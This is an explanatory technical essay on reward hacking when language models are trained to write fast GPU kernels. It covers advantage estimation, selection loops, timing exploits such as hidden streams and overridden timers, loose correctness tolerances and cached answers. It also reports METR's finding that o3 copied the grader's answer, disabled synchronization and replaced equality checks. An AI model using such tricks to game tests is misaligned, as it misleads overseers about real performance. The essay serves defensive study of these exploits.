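Suppose the critic predicts 1.2 for the task in the example. The exploit's advantage is then about 16.8, and the honest kernels keep advantages between −0.3 and +0.3. One exploit no longer changes the signs of the other advantages, at least at first. But the critic learns from the same scores, so if exploits come to make up 10% of the answers, an accurate critic will predict 2.88, and even the 1.5x kernel will get a negative advantage. A critic delays the problem but doesn't limit the size of the exploit's advantage. Some implementations also rescale advantages over a whole batch, which restores a limit but lets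 an extreme score shrink the other advantages.

*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) explains that the critic also lets PPO estimate a separate advantage for each token, the small unit of text that a model writes at each step. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the update reinforces the ordinary code around an exploit as strongly as the exploit itself.

PPO and GRPO also clip the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the batch. Baronio and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a token with a positive advantage gets zero gradient once its ratio passes the upper limit, so the update stops raising its probability. The update likewise stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once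 its ratio falls below the lower limit.

Clipping limits how far a token's probability moves, whether the exploit scored 18 or 374. It does not change the advantages, so if a legitimate kernel's advantage has the wrong sign, the kernel's probability still moves in the wrong direction. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every probability ratio is still 1. Kevin's training made two updates per batch, so clipping could act only on the second.

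The limits also apply to each batch separately. Suppose an exploit depends on one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If each batch raises that probability by 28%, it passes one half after 35 batches. The exploit would have to appear in every one of those batches, which is unlikely at first but becomes more likely as its probability rises. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that the limit isn't strict either. A ratio already outside the range can move further out because updates for other answers can still push it.

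Training can also become unstable for reasons unrelated to extreme scores. The first *CUDA Agent* run collapsed after 17 steps, which its developers traced to the rarity of GPU code in the base model's training data. The model gave some tokens probabilities near one in a billion, so small numerical errors made the probability ratios used in training fluctuate wildly. A collapse during kernel training is therefore not by itself evidence of an exploit.

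### Medians, quantiles and ranks

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is one of several recent methods that try to make advantages less sensitive to outliers. It replaces the group mean with a quantile, because a few high rewards can raise the mean and give competent answers negative advantages. In the kernel example, the 0.4 quantile gives a baseline of about 1.16, so the fast honest kernels have positive advantages again. But the method still divides by the standard deviation, so the advantage gap between honest kernels remains 0.15.

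Kim replaces the formula's baseline with the median and its divisor with the median distance from that median. On the sixteen kernels, this restores the honest gap to 3.5 but gives the exploit an advantage of about 98. Kim designed the method for small groups in mathematics training, where it raised one model's accuracy from 78.90% to 83.54% with two answers per problem. Those tests did not involve timed code or scores as extreme as a false speedup.

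Li, Tian and colleagues prove that a better baseline can't solve both problems if all differences in the group share one divisor. Either the divisor stays moderate and the outlier's advantage grows without limit, or the divisor grows with the outlier and the differences among the other answers vanish. They therefore compress each difference from the baseline before dividing, using a curve that leaves small differences almost unchanged and flattens for large ones. In the test on saved rewards, this preserved 52% of the contrast among the other answers, while a robust baseline alone preserved 3.5%, no better than ordinary GRPO.

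Another option is to use only the order of the scores. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) give the best answer an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between. They developed this for summarization and chat, where a second model supplies the scores and their exact size means little. *LEAP* (2026) uses ranks in GPU-kernel training, but does so to favor solutions that take fewer turns.

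The next table shows each method applied to the same sixteen kernels. Developers can offset an overall change of scale by adjusting the learning rate, so the advantages in different rows are not directly comparable. The values in the last column are comparable because they divide the exploit's advantage by the gap between the best and worst honest kernels.

| Method | Exploit, 18x | Best honest, 1.5x | Worst honest, 0.9x | Exploit ÷ honest gap |
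|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.87 | −0.18 | −0.33 | 26 |
| Mean subtracted, no division | 15.75 | −0.75 | −1.35 | 26 |
| Leave-one-out | 16.8 | −0.80 | −1.44 | 26 |
| 0.4 quantile, standard deviation | 4.14 | +0.08 | −0.06 | 28 |
| Median, median distance | 98 | +1.6 | −1.9 | 28 |
| Compressed differences | 3.3 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 1.7 |
| Ranks | 2 | +1.73 | −2 | 0.5 |

(The row for compressed differences assumes a baseline of 1.2 and a curve that levels off at 1.)

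Only the last two methods substantially reduce the exploit's weight relative to the signal from honest kernels, and both discard information about large speedups to do it. With ranks, a kernel five times as fast as the next gets the same extra advantage as one that is 5% faster. All seven methods still give the exploit the highest advantage in the group. They can keep the model learning from honest kernels, but repeated updates would favor an exploit that the harness accepts.

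Pass/fail rewards also remain vulnerable on hard tasks, even with a robust baseline. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that with a quantile baseline, a model trained on pass/fail rewards learns only from passes on hard tasks and only from failures on easy ones. If the only pass on a hard task is an exploit, the whole update for that task reinforces the exploit.

### Keeping the maximum

Many systems also search for fast kernels without changing the model. The simplest method, best-of-n, samples n kernels and keeps the fastest one that passes the correctness check. No group average or clipping limit applies, so best-of-n selects a single exploit if it scores above every legitimate kernel.

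If 1% of a model's kernels are exploits of this kind, the chance that best-of-n returns one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for 16 samples, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. Taking more samples gives the search more chances to find a kernel that is really fast, but it also makes the search more likely to return an exploit.

Under a pass/fail reward, all passing programs get the same score. If half of the model's programs pass honestly and 1% pass through an exploit, a system that picks a passing program at random will pick an exploit about 2% of the time, however many programs it samples. The system can also stop at the first pass, whereas a search for speed has no obvious stopping point. As in training, this protection depends on honest passes being common.

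Kevin's evaluation took the fastest correct kernel out of 128 per task. If 1% of kernels were undetected exploits, 72% of tasks would have at least one. This shows how reliable screening for exploits has to be. It doesn't estimate how many of Kevin's results were false, since Baronio and colleagues screened for known exploits before scoring. Across 100 tasks, replacing one real speedup of 1.2x with a false 18x would raise the mean by about 0.17.

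Evolutionary search repeatedly selects high-scoring programs. The system stores programs with their scores, shows some of the best to a language model and prompts it for an improved version, which is added to the store. Li and colleagues ran such a search as a comparison for CUDA-L1, with up to four high-scoring kernels in each prompt. The search required no training and let DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, achieve a speedup above 1.01x on 162 of 250 KernelBench tasks, up from 18. The method works because the model can build on good code it has already written, but the model can also build on any exploit in the store.

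Liu and colleagues used both kinds of selection when testing their trained model. They put the four highest-scoring earlier turns into each new prompt and reported results for both the last turn and the best turn so far. On KernelBench's tasks with short sequences of operations, 31.6% of last-turn kernels were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Keeping the best turn instead raised this to 47.8%. Their rejection rule screened these kernels too. Without reliable screening, an outsider could not tell how much of such a gain came from better kernels rather than false scores.

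### CUDA-L1's exemplar loop

CUDA-L1 combines training and selection. Every kernel that ran and passed the correctness check went into a database with its speedup. Each training prompt included two of these kernels with their scores, and the model had to explain which was faster and why before writing a better one. GRPO then used the new kernel's score to update the model, and the kernel could become an example in later prompts. An exploit could therefore spread through both the model's weights and its prompts.

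To choose the examples, Li and colleagues sorted the database into buckets by score and drew two different buckets. The probability of drawing a bucket first was proportional to

exp((bucket's mean score − mean over all buckets) ÷ τ)

where τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. This is the same kind of exponential that governs the best policy under a KL penalty. With τ = 1, a bucket of exploits at 18x is about 15 million times as likely to be drawn first as a bucket of honest kernels at 1.5x. With τ = 5, it is still 27 times as likely.

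Li and colleagues subtracted the mean over all buckets to keep large scores from dominating, but this doesn't change the probability of drawing any bucket. The subtraction multiplies every bucket's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Drawing from two different buckets helps somewhat, because exploits with similar scores share a bucket and can fill only one of the two places, though exploits with different scores could still fill both.

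GRPO's normalization doesn't help here because the selection rule uses the raw speedups. Li and colleagues remeasured large speedups on another GPU of the same type and accepted the score only if the two results differed by less than 10%. This check removes most scores that are high by chance, but an exploit that consistently produces false timings would pass.

The loop improved CUDA-L1's results. Training with plain GRPO and no examples in the prompts reached a mean speedup of 2.41x on KernelBench, while adding examples chosen by score raised it to 3.12x. Examples chosen at random gave 2.14x, so the benefit seems to come from the preference for high scorers.

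In the initial version, about a third of the final kernels used the same timing loophole. The exploit may have spread through shared examples, but GRPO alone could also have spread it, and no experiment separated the two effects. Fixing the timer alone would not have removed the exploit from the loop, because the stored kernels would have kept their false scores and kept appearing in later prompts until someone timed them again or deleted them.

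## Why a running time is harder to trust than a test result

False scores could stay in CUDA-L1's database because nobody can check a saved running time the way they can check a saved output. Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers. The harness can write the sorted list to a file, copy the file to another machine and check a week later that the numbers are in order and none is missing. If the check has a bug, someone can fix it and rerun it on the same file. By then the program has finished and can't affect the check.

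A running time measures a single run, and repeating the run can give a different time because the conditions are slightly different. There is also no correct time to compare it with. A sorting task, for example, determines what the sorted list must be, but not whether sorting it should take 2.0 or 2.3 milliseconds. The timing code also often runs in the same process as the program, so they share memory and the program can change functions that the harness uses.

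Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained models to write fast solutions to programming-contest problems. They tried to convert times recorded on busy training machines into the times an isolated machine would have given, but on 36,660 pairs of measurements, their fitted formulas did worse than guessing the average. They therefore could not correct the timings afterwards, whereas a faulty test can be fixed and rerun on old outputs.

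This distinction between test results and running times has exceptions. Some correct GPU programs add numbers in an order that changes from run to run, so their outputs differ slightly in rounding. A running time has no correct value, but it does have a minimum. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel tasks, estimates this minimum from the arithmetic a task requires, the data it must move and the chip's peak speeds. For one task on an Nvidia B200, the estimate is 0.06 milliseconds. The benchmark treats any measured time below the minimum as a reason to inspect the kernel. This check would miss an error in which the timer reports 0.1 milliseconds for a kernel that really takes 0.5, because 0.1 is still above the minimum.

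### From submitted code to reward

Timing a GPU is awkward because the CPU doesn't wait for it. When a program launches a kernel, the CPU only adds the work to a queue, called a stream, so reading the CPU's clock before and after the launch would measure little more than the queuing. The harness therefore times the work in three steps, each of which the submitted code can affect. It places markers in the stream before and after the program's work, waits for the GPU to finish (synchronization), and reads the time between the markers.

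| Step | What the harness does | What the submitted code can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Start of timing | Places the first marker | Whether some work happens earlier, while the program loads |
| Launch | Calls the program | Which stream, thread or process gets the work |
| Execution | Lets the GPU run | Whether the work happens now, later or not at all |
| Synchronization | Waits for the GPU | Whether the waiting function still works |
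| End of timing | Places the second marker and reads the time | Whether the function that reports the time still works |
| Division by the baseline | Divides the reference time by the new time | Settings that also affect the reference program |

Many of these possibilities have occurred in practice. On Nvidia chips, the SOL-ExecBench developers saw agents move work to background threads and unrecorded streams, and replace the function that reports elapsed time. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, also includes defenses against altered timing functions and work hidden outside the measured period.

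Unlike a test result, a speedup depends on a second measurement, the running time of the reference, so an agent can raise it by slowing the reference. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), kernel-writing agents tried to change numerical settings that apply to the whole process, including the precision of matrix multiplication. If a changed setting slowed the reference from 2 milliseconds to 4, the speedup would double even if the new kernel's own time stayed the same. The harness now restores those settings before it times the reference.

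### CUDA-L1's extra streams

CUDA-L1's main exploit worked at the launch step. KernelBench's harness placed both timing markers in the main stream, and a marker waits only for the work ahead of it in its own stream. During training, the model began to write programs that ran their work in additional streams they created. The second marker then had little to wait for, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still computing. If the work took 2 milliseconds but the main stream was clear after 0.1, the harness would report 0.1 milliseconds.

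After placing the second marker, the harness waited for the whole GPU to finish before reading the time between the markers. The output was therefore complete when it was compared with the reference.

Li and colleagues found the exploit in 82 of 250 generated implementations, or 32.8%. It produced an overall measured speedup of 18x without making the computation any faster, so the fault was entirely in the measurement. Under a pass/fail reward, these programs would have deserved their reward of 1 because they did the required work and returned the right answer. Even a thorough check of the finished outputs would have accepted them.

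Programs can also use several streams legitimately to run independent operations at the same time, so their presence alone doesn't prove cheating. Li and colleagues made the main stream wait for all the program's other streams before the harness placed the second marker. They concluded that instructions in the prompt would not have been enough. Their fix works for streams that the harness tracks, but a program can also move work to a thread or process that the harness doesn't monitor.

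SOL-ExecBench reports a subtler version involving CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations once and then replay it. In one submission, the recording missed the kernel because the kernel ran on a different stream. The first pass did the computation and filled the output with correct values, but the replays that the harness timed did nothing. A programmer could make the same mistake by accident, and a speed reward would still reinforce it.

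Their harness now bans multiple streams. This closes a large class of loopholes, but it also keeps legitimate programs from using a helpful technique, so they may be unable to match a baseline that uses it. The developers accept this tradeoff because large language-model kernels usually gain little from extra streams.

CUDA-L1 also had a problem at the execution step. Users on GitHub noticed that some programs returned an object that looked like a finished output but did its computation only when the harness compared it with the reference, after timing had ended. Li and colleagues responded by requiring an ordinary output with its values already stored in memory.

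### An answer taken from the grader

Some programs interfere with both the output and the clock. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). METR had asked o3 to write a fast kernel for computing running totals, and METR's scoring program compared the kernel's result with a known correct answer.

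The code o3 wrote searched the scoring program's memory, found the correct answer already there and returned it. It also disabled synchronization, so the scoring program no longer waited for the GPU before reading the clock. The kernel appeared to take almost no time, and its answer was correct. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

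Moving the correct answer to another process would have prevented the first trick but not the second, because the code could still have switched off the waiting.

People can also be tempted to manipulate timing. METR pays people to attempt its tasks for comparison and gives them a financial incentive to score well. They rarely cheat, but METR has occasionally seen them start their clock late.

### Wrong times without tampering

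A measured speedup can be wrong even when the program doesn't tamper with the timer. *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a compiler's O3 setting produced faster programs than O2, while varying details that should have been irrelevant, such as the order in which the build tools joined a program's files. For one benchmark program, the apparent speedup from O3 ranged from 0.92x (a slowdown) to 1.10x. In a tiny test program, changing the size of an unused text setting often changed the running time by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

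These details change where code and data sit in memory, which affects how well the processor can fetch them. The error is a bias, because it stays the same every time the same program runs in the same setup. A researcher could repeat the measurement a hundred times, get a very narrow margin of error and still draw the wrong conclusion. Mytkowicz and colleagues surveyed 133 research papers and found none that dealt with the problem adequately. According to *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance* (2026), researchers still often treat such effects as random error that they can average out.

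One remedy is to vary the setup deliberately. The research tool *Stabilizer* repeatedly moves a program's functions and data around in memory during a run, so the average covers many layouts. When its developers used it to compare O3 with O2 across a standard set of programs, they could not distinguish the difference from noise.

*How to benchmark* (2026) says that ordinary benchmarking is mostly good enough and that strict control matters when the differences are very small. That is reasonable for an engineer checking whether a new kernel is twice as fast, but GRPO can magnify very small differences. If sixteen correct kernels are equally fast, noise still gives them slightly different speed scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns those differences into full-size advantages. The model then trains on noise as strongly as it would on real differences in speed.

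Timing noise depends heavily on where the code runs. Chambon and colleagues first timed programs on the machines that were also running the training. When they reran unchanged code there, its ranking against a fixed set of human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 percentage points. The original tests added to the problem because they took only 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could reorder the results. The team wrote larger tests and moved the timing to a separate cluster. Conditions still drifted there, and correcting for the drift raised the rank correlation between old and new timings of the same code from 0.54 to 0.96.

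### A steady baseline and an unsteady program

One common safeguard is to time an unchanged program against itself to check that the speedup is close to 1x. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, did this in November for their benchmark of 32 scientific programs that run on CPUs. Repeated tests on three tasks came within 2% of 1x. Single runs of the unchanged programs for all 32 tasks gave speedups between 0.923x and 1.017x, with a median of 0.999x.

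Steady timings for the baseline don't establish that the timings of optimized programs are equally steady. For one optimized program, repeated timings on inputs of the same size had a typical variation (standard deviation divided by the mean) of 34.06%, compared with 3.48% for the baseline. A short run can vary more in relative terms because a one-millisecond delay is 1% of a 100-millisecond run but 25% of a 4-millisecond run. The comparison covers a single program, so the tenfold difference may not be typical. Still, a team that calibrates its timer on the original code can badly underestimate the noise in the scores it assigns to optimized programs.

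A small timing error can also determine whether a program earns any reward. Accelerate Bench rewards a correct program only if it runs faster than the original. When Liu, Li and colleagues increased every baseline time by 1% and rescored 625 correct submissions, 50 that had earned nothing received a reward.

### Average ratios and lucky winners

Dividing one noisy time by another introduces a further error. Suppose the baseline and the new program are identical, and each run takes either 1 or 2 milliseconds with equal probability. The four possible pairs of running times are then equally likely.

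| Baseline | New program | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1 ms | 1x |
| 1 ms | 2 ms | 0.5x |
| 2 ms | 1 ms | 2x |
| 2 ms | 2 ms | 1x |

Both programs average 1.5 milliseconds, but the average speedup is 1.125x. Swapping the labels gives the same result, so each program appears 12.5% faster than the other. This happens because halving the time by chance adds 1 to the speedup, while doubling it by chance subtracts only 0.5.

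For moderate noise that is independent in the two programs, the inflation is roughly

average speedup ≈ (mean baseline time ÷ mean new time) × (1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of the new program's time divided by its mean. With the 3.48% variation of Accelerate Bench's baseline, the inflation would be about 0.1%. With 34.06%, it would be about 12%. Of two programs with the same average time, the more erratic one would therefore earn the higher reward. Unlike a single lucky timing, erratic behavior is a property of the program, so a model could learn to produce it.

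Accelerate Bench avoids this by adding up the times before dividing. In the example above, both totals are 6 milliseconds, so the speedup is exactly 1x. KernelBench also averages times before dividing. CUDA-L1 averaged the ratios in its final evaluation, but on a dedicated GPU with 2% noise the inflation would be only 0.04%.

On a less controlled machine, the errors can be much larger. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) reports timing 500 pairs of identical programs with a standard tool. The average measured speedup was 1.12x, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed 1.91x. Averaging ratios probably explains only part of the excess over 1x, since symmetric noise with that spread would give an average of about 1.05x. Running order may also have contributed, because the second program can benefit from data the first left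 in fast memory.

The 1.91x matters more for a search that keeps its best result. If a model submitted 16 copies of the baseline under those conditions, there would be a 56% chance that at least one landed in the luckiest 5%. Much lower noise can still produce a false speedup. Suppose the timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, and a search times 100 kernels that are all exactly as fast as the baseline. The fastest measurement will typically be about 12.5% too short, so the winner will appear to be 1.14x faster than the baseline. Timing more kernels increases this expected error.

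Timing the winner again and using only the new measurement removes this kind of luck. Every winner must be timed again, not just those with suspiciously high scores, because a false 1.14x speedup looks plausible.

### What a usable measurement costs

CUDA-L1's training protocol gives an idea of the effort involved. Li and colleagues found that timings of the same kernel varied enough to destabilize training, and they adopted seven measures:

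1. Each evaluation had a GPU to itself, since sharing one increased the variation even when the GPU looked almost idle.
2. Every round ran both the reference and the new kernel, in random order, to balance the effects of warming up.
3. The rounds continued for 30 minutes per kernel, which allowed between tens of thousands and a million of them.
4. The team divided the results into seven groups and discarded the evaluation if the variance between the group averages exceeded 0.005.
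5. The reward was the median of the seven averages.
6. The team rounded speedups towards 1x, so that 1.118 became 1.11 and 0.992 became 1.00.
7. A speedup above 3x, or more than twice the previous record, needed confirmation within 10% on a second GPU of the same type.

Scoring a group of 16 kernels at 30 minutes each takes eight GPU-hours. Kevin's final training run sampled 20,480 kernels, so scoring them all at that rate would have taken more than 10,000 GPU-hours. By contrast, KernelBench usually times each kernel 100 times, which takes a fifth of a second for a 2-millisecond kernel.

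These seven steps make the measurement more precise, but a kernel that runs its work on another stream, outside what the timer measures, would still pass all of them. Stopping that exploit required a separate fix to the timer, and an exploit at a different step may require another.

### Simulators and instruction counts

Another approach is to replace physical time with a repeatable measure. Shypula and colleagues switched to gem5, which simulates a processor in detail and counts the clock ticks a program would need. A deterministic program gets the same count every time, so anyone can rerun it and check the score, as they could check its output. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses gem5 for a training reward in which a copy of the original program scores exactly 1, whereas on real hardware the copy could seem faster by chance.

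But a repeatable measurement can still be biased. Mytkowicz and colleagues found that on m5, a forerunner of gem5, one program's apparent speedup from O3 varied between 0.8x and 1.1x depending on the order of its files. Simulation is also slow, and *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) warns that simulated results don't necessarily match physical performance. A model trained on simulated ticks could learn to write code that suits the simulated processor better than a real one. And the reward in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* is still a ratio with no upper limit.

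Counting the instructions that a CPU executes is cheaper. In the experiments of *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, physical times varied by 12% on average and instruction counts by 0.03%, a difference of about 400 times. *COFFE* (2025), a benchmark for efficient code, explains why with a standard formula:

CPU time = instruction count × clock cycles per instruction × length of a cycle

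When other software slows the machine down, a program's instructions take longer to run, but their number stays the same. On ordinary code, the instruction count also correlates closely with running time, with reported correlations of 0.96 to 1.0. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) therefore trains models on the logarithm of instruction counts, which compresses their range.

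But the instruction count omits the other two factors in the formula. A program that executes fewer instructions but spends longer waiting for memory can score better even though it is slower. This makes the count less useful for GPU kernels, where much of the optimization consists of moving data more efficiently and doing more work in parallel. Instruction counts and gem5 have been shown to work mainly on CPU programs, while the kernel projects discussed so far time real GPUs.

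### Test harnesses are open to tampering too

Test results aren't safe by default either. In METR's other two examples, o3 attacked the checking of answers. In one, it replaced the equality operator in PyTorch, so that when the scoring program compared o3's answer with the correct one, the result was always true. In the other, on programming-contest problems, it replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that reported success every time. This second case involved a plain pass/fail test with no timing, and the exploit defeated it completely.

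Both tricks depended on the code running where it could alter the checker. A developer can prevent this by running the code in a sealed environment, copying out only its answer, and comparing that answer in a separate process. Replacing the equality operator inside the sealed environment then has no effect on the comparison outside. The tests may still be weak, and the model may have seen the expected answers, but those are faults in the tests that better tests can fix.

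A distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) helps explain why the same remedy is less effective for running times. The paper distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives. The replaced evaluator is an example of the first. CUDA-L1's extra streams are closer to the second, since the speedup formula remained intact but received a false time.

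They also show that interfering with part of a system can help an agent get reward only if there is a causal path from the agent's action, through that part, to the reward. Separating the checker removes every path except the one through the answer, which is the path the developer wants. With a speed reward, the path has to run through the code's execution, because that is what the harness measures. Developers can protect the timing functions and the baseline, but they can't stop the code from influencing how it runs.

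Reinforcement learning usually assumes secure feedback, meaning that the agent always receives the true reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens without that assumption, using a simulated world in which the distance between two blocks stores the reward and the agent can push the blocks. Submitted code can similarly interfere with a timer that runs in the same process. The model needn't plan this, since training will reinforce any program that happens to do it.

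Isolation can at least protect the clock. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in the software that serves a complete language model. A client in a separate process, whose clock the kernel can't alter, measures the time from sending a request to receiving the response. If the kernel moves work to another stream or thread, that work either delays the response and counts towards the time, or finishes too late and makes the response wrong. This would defeat the extra-stream exploit without a list of forbidden techniques.

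Timing the whole response gives a weaker signal of how much a kernel has improved. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the response time, making it twice as fast shortens the response by only 2.5%. Measurements in RealisticTritonBench vary by about 1% between runs, and its pass mark allows for a 2% slowdown. Many worthwhile improvements to a single kernel would be hard to detect, let alone rank for training. Timing the kernel alone gives a clearer signal but leaves the timer more exposed to interference from the code it measures.

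Even with an external clock, someone has to decide when timing starts. Accelerate Bench excludes building and one-time setup from its timings, which makes sense for programs that people build once and run many times. But a program can then shift work into the untimed period, so the harness needs fresh inputs to prevent it from preparing answers in advance. Isolation doesn't remove the effects of memory layout or temperature either. And if a program skips part of the computation, even a perfectly secure clock will correctly show that it ran fast, so only the output check can reject it.

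## How loose correctness checks make skipped work pay

An output check that uses a few random inputs, often all of one size, covers only part of what a program is supposed to do. The program can still pass if it skips work that doesn't affect the result of the check. Skipping that work doesn't in itself increase a pass/fail reward, but it increases a measured-speed reward because the program takes less time to run.

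Suppose a task takes ten steps of 1 millisecond each, and the tests would catch a mistake in only eight of them. A program that does all ten steps takes 10 milliseconds, while one that skips the two unchecked steps takes 8 milliseconds but is useless to anyone who needed those steps. Both pass the tests, so a pass/fail reward gives each 1. With the full program as the baseline, the shortened one has a speedup of 10/8, or 1.25x.

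If a program spends a share u of its running time on work that the correctness check doesn't cover, skipping that work multiplies its speedup by 1/(1 − u). The factor is 2 if half the time is unchecked and 100 if 99% is. This gain multiplies any speedup from honest optimization, so a kernel that is already 1.2 times as fast as the baseline becomes 1.5 times as fast by skipping unchecked work that takes a fifth of its running time. With an accurate timer, the highest-scoring program therefore does no unchecked work.

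Training can reinforce even a small gain from skipped work. If fifteen kernels in a group of sixteen do all ten steps and score about 1x, with 2% timing noise, the one that skips two steps gets a GRPO advantage of about 3.7. A false speedup of 374x would get almost the same advantage.

A model trained with a pass/fail reward can also drift into leaving out the two steps. If the steps sometimes crash the program, leaving them out makes a pass more likely. But when the model can already pass a task, a pass/fail reward gives it little reason to look for steps to skip, whereas a speed reward increases with each one it skips.

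### Five inputs or a thousand

Li and colleagues considered KernelBench's five random inputs too few and used 1,000 for CUDA-L1. If a program gives a wrong answer on a fraction q of random inputs, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of random inputs with a wrong answer | Chance of passing 5 tests | Chance of passing 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | practically 0 |
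| 1% | 95% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 37% |
| 0%, but wrong on inputs the generator never produces | 100% | 100% |

The thousand tests are much better at catching intermittent faults, but they don't help with the last row, which covers a good deal of the work a kernel can skip. The kernel that returned its input unchanged and was measured at 374x gave the right answer whenever no input was negative, so it would pass all thousand tests if the generator produced only non-negative numbers.

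### Answers smaller than the tolerance

More inputs don't help with a loose tolerance either. KernelBench accepts an output if, at every position,

|output − reference| ≤ a + b × |reference|

where a and b are both 0.01 for 16-bit numbers and 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers. The first term doesn't depend on the size of the correct answer. If every correct value is smaller than a, an output consisting entirely of zeros passes.

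Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output of all zeros passes the correctness check on 4 of the first 60 KernelBench tasks at 16-bit precision and on 2 of them at 32-bit. One of these tasks is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 0.0000025, which is about 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance.

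Two kernels in the researchers' own results had benefited from this. One split each row into chunks of 1,024 and applied softmax to each chunk, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. A correct kernel needs the total for the whole row before it can finish any entry, and the chunked version avoided that work. It scored 1.741x, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output. They investigated it because its score of 283x was physically impossible for the task. By the formula above, doing 0.3% of the work should give a speedup of about 333x, which is close to that score.

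These kernels came from ordinary sampling of a model that nobody had trained to exploit the check. Training on the speed ratio would have reinforced both, and best-of-n would have picked the second over any softmax kernel that did the full computation. KernelBench's separate screen for cheating also missed them, because it checks for calls to existing libraries and they made none.

In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 write an optimized kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, and made it retry until each kernel passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the accepted kernels were empty, so they computed nothing and accessed no memory. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had failed silently or stopped too early, but a speed reward would have rewarded the empty kernels either way.

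A smaller tolerance catches more skipped work but also rejects some correct kernels, which often have to reorder additions to run fast and so round differently. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to fit a separate tolerance to each operation and number format. That attempt raised the detection rate for deliberately broken kernels from 73.2% to 82.4%, but it also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct ones.

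Other checks avoid part of this trade-off. Agarwal and colleagues measure the error relative to the size of the correct output, compare how much of the output each program wrote, and test known properties, such as whether softmax rows add up to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both of their false results.

### How many accepted kernels are wrong

Shah and Shrestha also checked how often such gaps matter in practice. They ran stricter tests on 2,638 kernels that the pipeline behind DR. KERNEL's public training data had already accepted. The tests included other input sizes, extreme values, repeated runs and lower-precision arithmetic, and 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one. The standard KernelBench check accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter tests rejected, and it rejected only 14 that the stricter tests accepted.

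They found that 39.5% of the kernels would fail at any tolerance. Most of these failures come from one test, which puts infinities and "not a number" values into the input and requires the kernel to pass them on as the PyTorch reference does. A kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs. Without that test, the figure falls to 8.7%, although 42.9% of the kernels still fail at least one test.

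The audit measures how many faults the usual check misses, but not how many of them a speed reward would encourage, since many save no time. Mishandling an infinity, for example, may be an oversight. Keeping a running total in 16-bit arithmetic when the reference uses 32-bit can make a kernel faster, so a speed reward is more likely to encourage that fault.

### Cached answers and smaller problems

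CUDA-L1's training produced two exploits that skip work. Li and colleagues found that one of them stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned that result when a later input arrived at the same address. A few of these reused answers fell within the correctness check's tolerance.

An old answer could pass if different inputs have nearly the same correct output. Suppose the task is to average 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1. The average is nearly always within 0.01 of 0.5, and the averages of two different inputs typically differ by about 0.004. KernelBench's 16-bit tolerance would allow a difference of about 0.015, so the old answer would almost always pass. So would a program that ignored its input and returned 0.5.

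In the other exploit, the model's code reduced the task's parameters, such as the batch size (the number of examples processed at once) or the dimensions of the data. Processing a quarter of the batch takes roughly a quarter of the time, so the code would get a measured speedup of about 4x if the harness accepted the output.

Li and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that ruled out both tricks. Whenever the reward jumped sharply, they also had a second model inspect the code and compare it with the three most similar known exploits. This is a sensible way to look for speedups of 18x or 4x, but a program that skips two steps out of ten for a 1.25x speedup would probably not trigger an inspection.

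### Attacks on the check and on the clock

The most detailed count of speed exploits comes from Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench*, which reported in March 2026 on agents that had tried to optimize the benchmark's tasks over several rounds. Automatic checks and a language model that reviewed the code flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common types of exploit account for 560 of them.

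| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% | Output check |
| Overriding the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Clock |
| Hiding work on streams the timer doesn't cover | 100 | 2.5% | Clock |
| Returning cached outputs during timing | 67 | 1.6% | Output check |

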